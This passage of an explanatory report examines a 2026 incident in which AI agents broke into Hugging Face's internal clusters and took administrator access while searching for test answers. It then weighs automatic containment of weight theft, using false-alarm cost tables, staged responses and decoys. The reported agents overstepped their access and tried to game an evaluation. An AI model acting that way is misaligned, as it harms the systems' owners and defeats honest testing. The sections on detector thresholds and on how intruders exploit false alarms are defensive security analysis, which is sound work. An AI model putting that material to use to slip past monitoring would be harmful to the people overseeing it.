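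Hugging Face did better. Its anomaly detectors, with a language model sorting their alarms, flagged the intrusion when several signals fitted together, though not immediately. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) says several tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, adds that each early probe was too weak on its own to reach the threshold for escalation.

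The weekend timing didn't help. The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, when they carried out about 7,700 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions. By late that evening they had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, less than 13 hours after starting on them, according to Willison. Hugging Face cut off their network access on Monday. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

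The agents' last recorded action came about 40 hours after they gained that access. Network logs rule out bulk copying from the internal database they had reached, and the agents were looking for test answers. But in 40 hours, a thief could copy 1.8 terabytes at 100 megabits per second. Hugging Face responded several times faster than Mandiant's median, but that would still have been too slow to stop the theft of a 1-terabyte file at that speed.

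### Automatic cut-off

Sivesind concludes from the Palo Alto Networks figures that companies should authorise AI systems to contain an intrusion without waiting for a person. This would reduce containment time from hours or days to seconds, but every false alarm would also cause an interruption.

The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on the cost of each response. For three responses, the table shows the $78 million loss from the earlier example divided by the cost of a false alarm. It again assumes 10,000 machines scored once a day and one attempted theft a year. The response costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that each response works.

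| Response to an alarm | Cost of one false alarm | Acceptable false alarms per theft stopped | Highest acceptable false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask two employees to confirm the transfer | $100 | 780,000 | 21% |
| Slow the transfer for an hour | $10,000 | 7,800 | 0.2% |
| Stop all traffic from the cluster | $1 million | 78 | 0.002% |

If thieves tried only once a decade, all the acceptable false alarm rates would be ten times lower. To justify stopping the cluster, a detector could then wrongly flag no more than 2 machine-days in a million, which is even stricter than Axelsson's 1 in 100,000. The 21 per cent false alarm rate for asking employees is also unrealistic, because it would mean about 2,100 questions a day, and employees would soon approve them all without reading them.

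Using the responses in sequence works better than choosing one. Asking an employee whether they planned a suspicious transfer doesn't stop a thief who can finish in 13 minutes. But if the system first slows the transfer to 10 megabits per second, only 4.5 gigabytes can leave in the next hour while someone checks. The question should go through a separate channel, since an intruder using the employee's account could otherwise answer it. The system stops the transfer if nobody confirms it or if an independent detector also raises an alarm.

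For a copy inside a cloud that takes a single request, the equivalent is to hold the request until a second person approves it.

The developer can also make the final step less disruptive by stopping less. Inference servers keep the weights in memory, so blocking one account from reading the stored file needn't interrupt customers. The developer can therefore set a much lower threshold for blocking that account than for shutting down the whole service. Pausing one evaluation on 27 June would have delayed some of OpenAI's research, whereas by 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

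Intruders could exploit an automatic response by deliberately setting off false alarms, either to disrupt the service or to make staff raise the threshold or turn the system off. A developer can make this harder by reserving the most drastic response for signals that have hardly any innocent explanation. Lee recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials and fake clusters, because AI agents find it hard to tell them from real ones. A fake weight file would also work as a decoy. No legitimate program needs to read it, so blocking any account that tries would rarely interrupt real work, and the block could take effect before the intruder found the real file.
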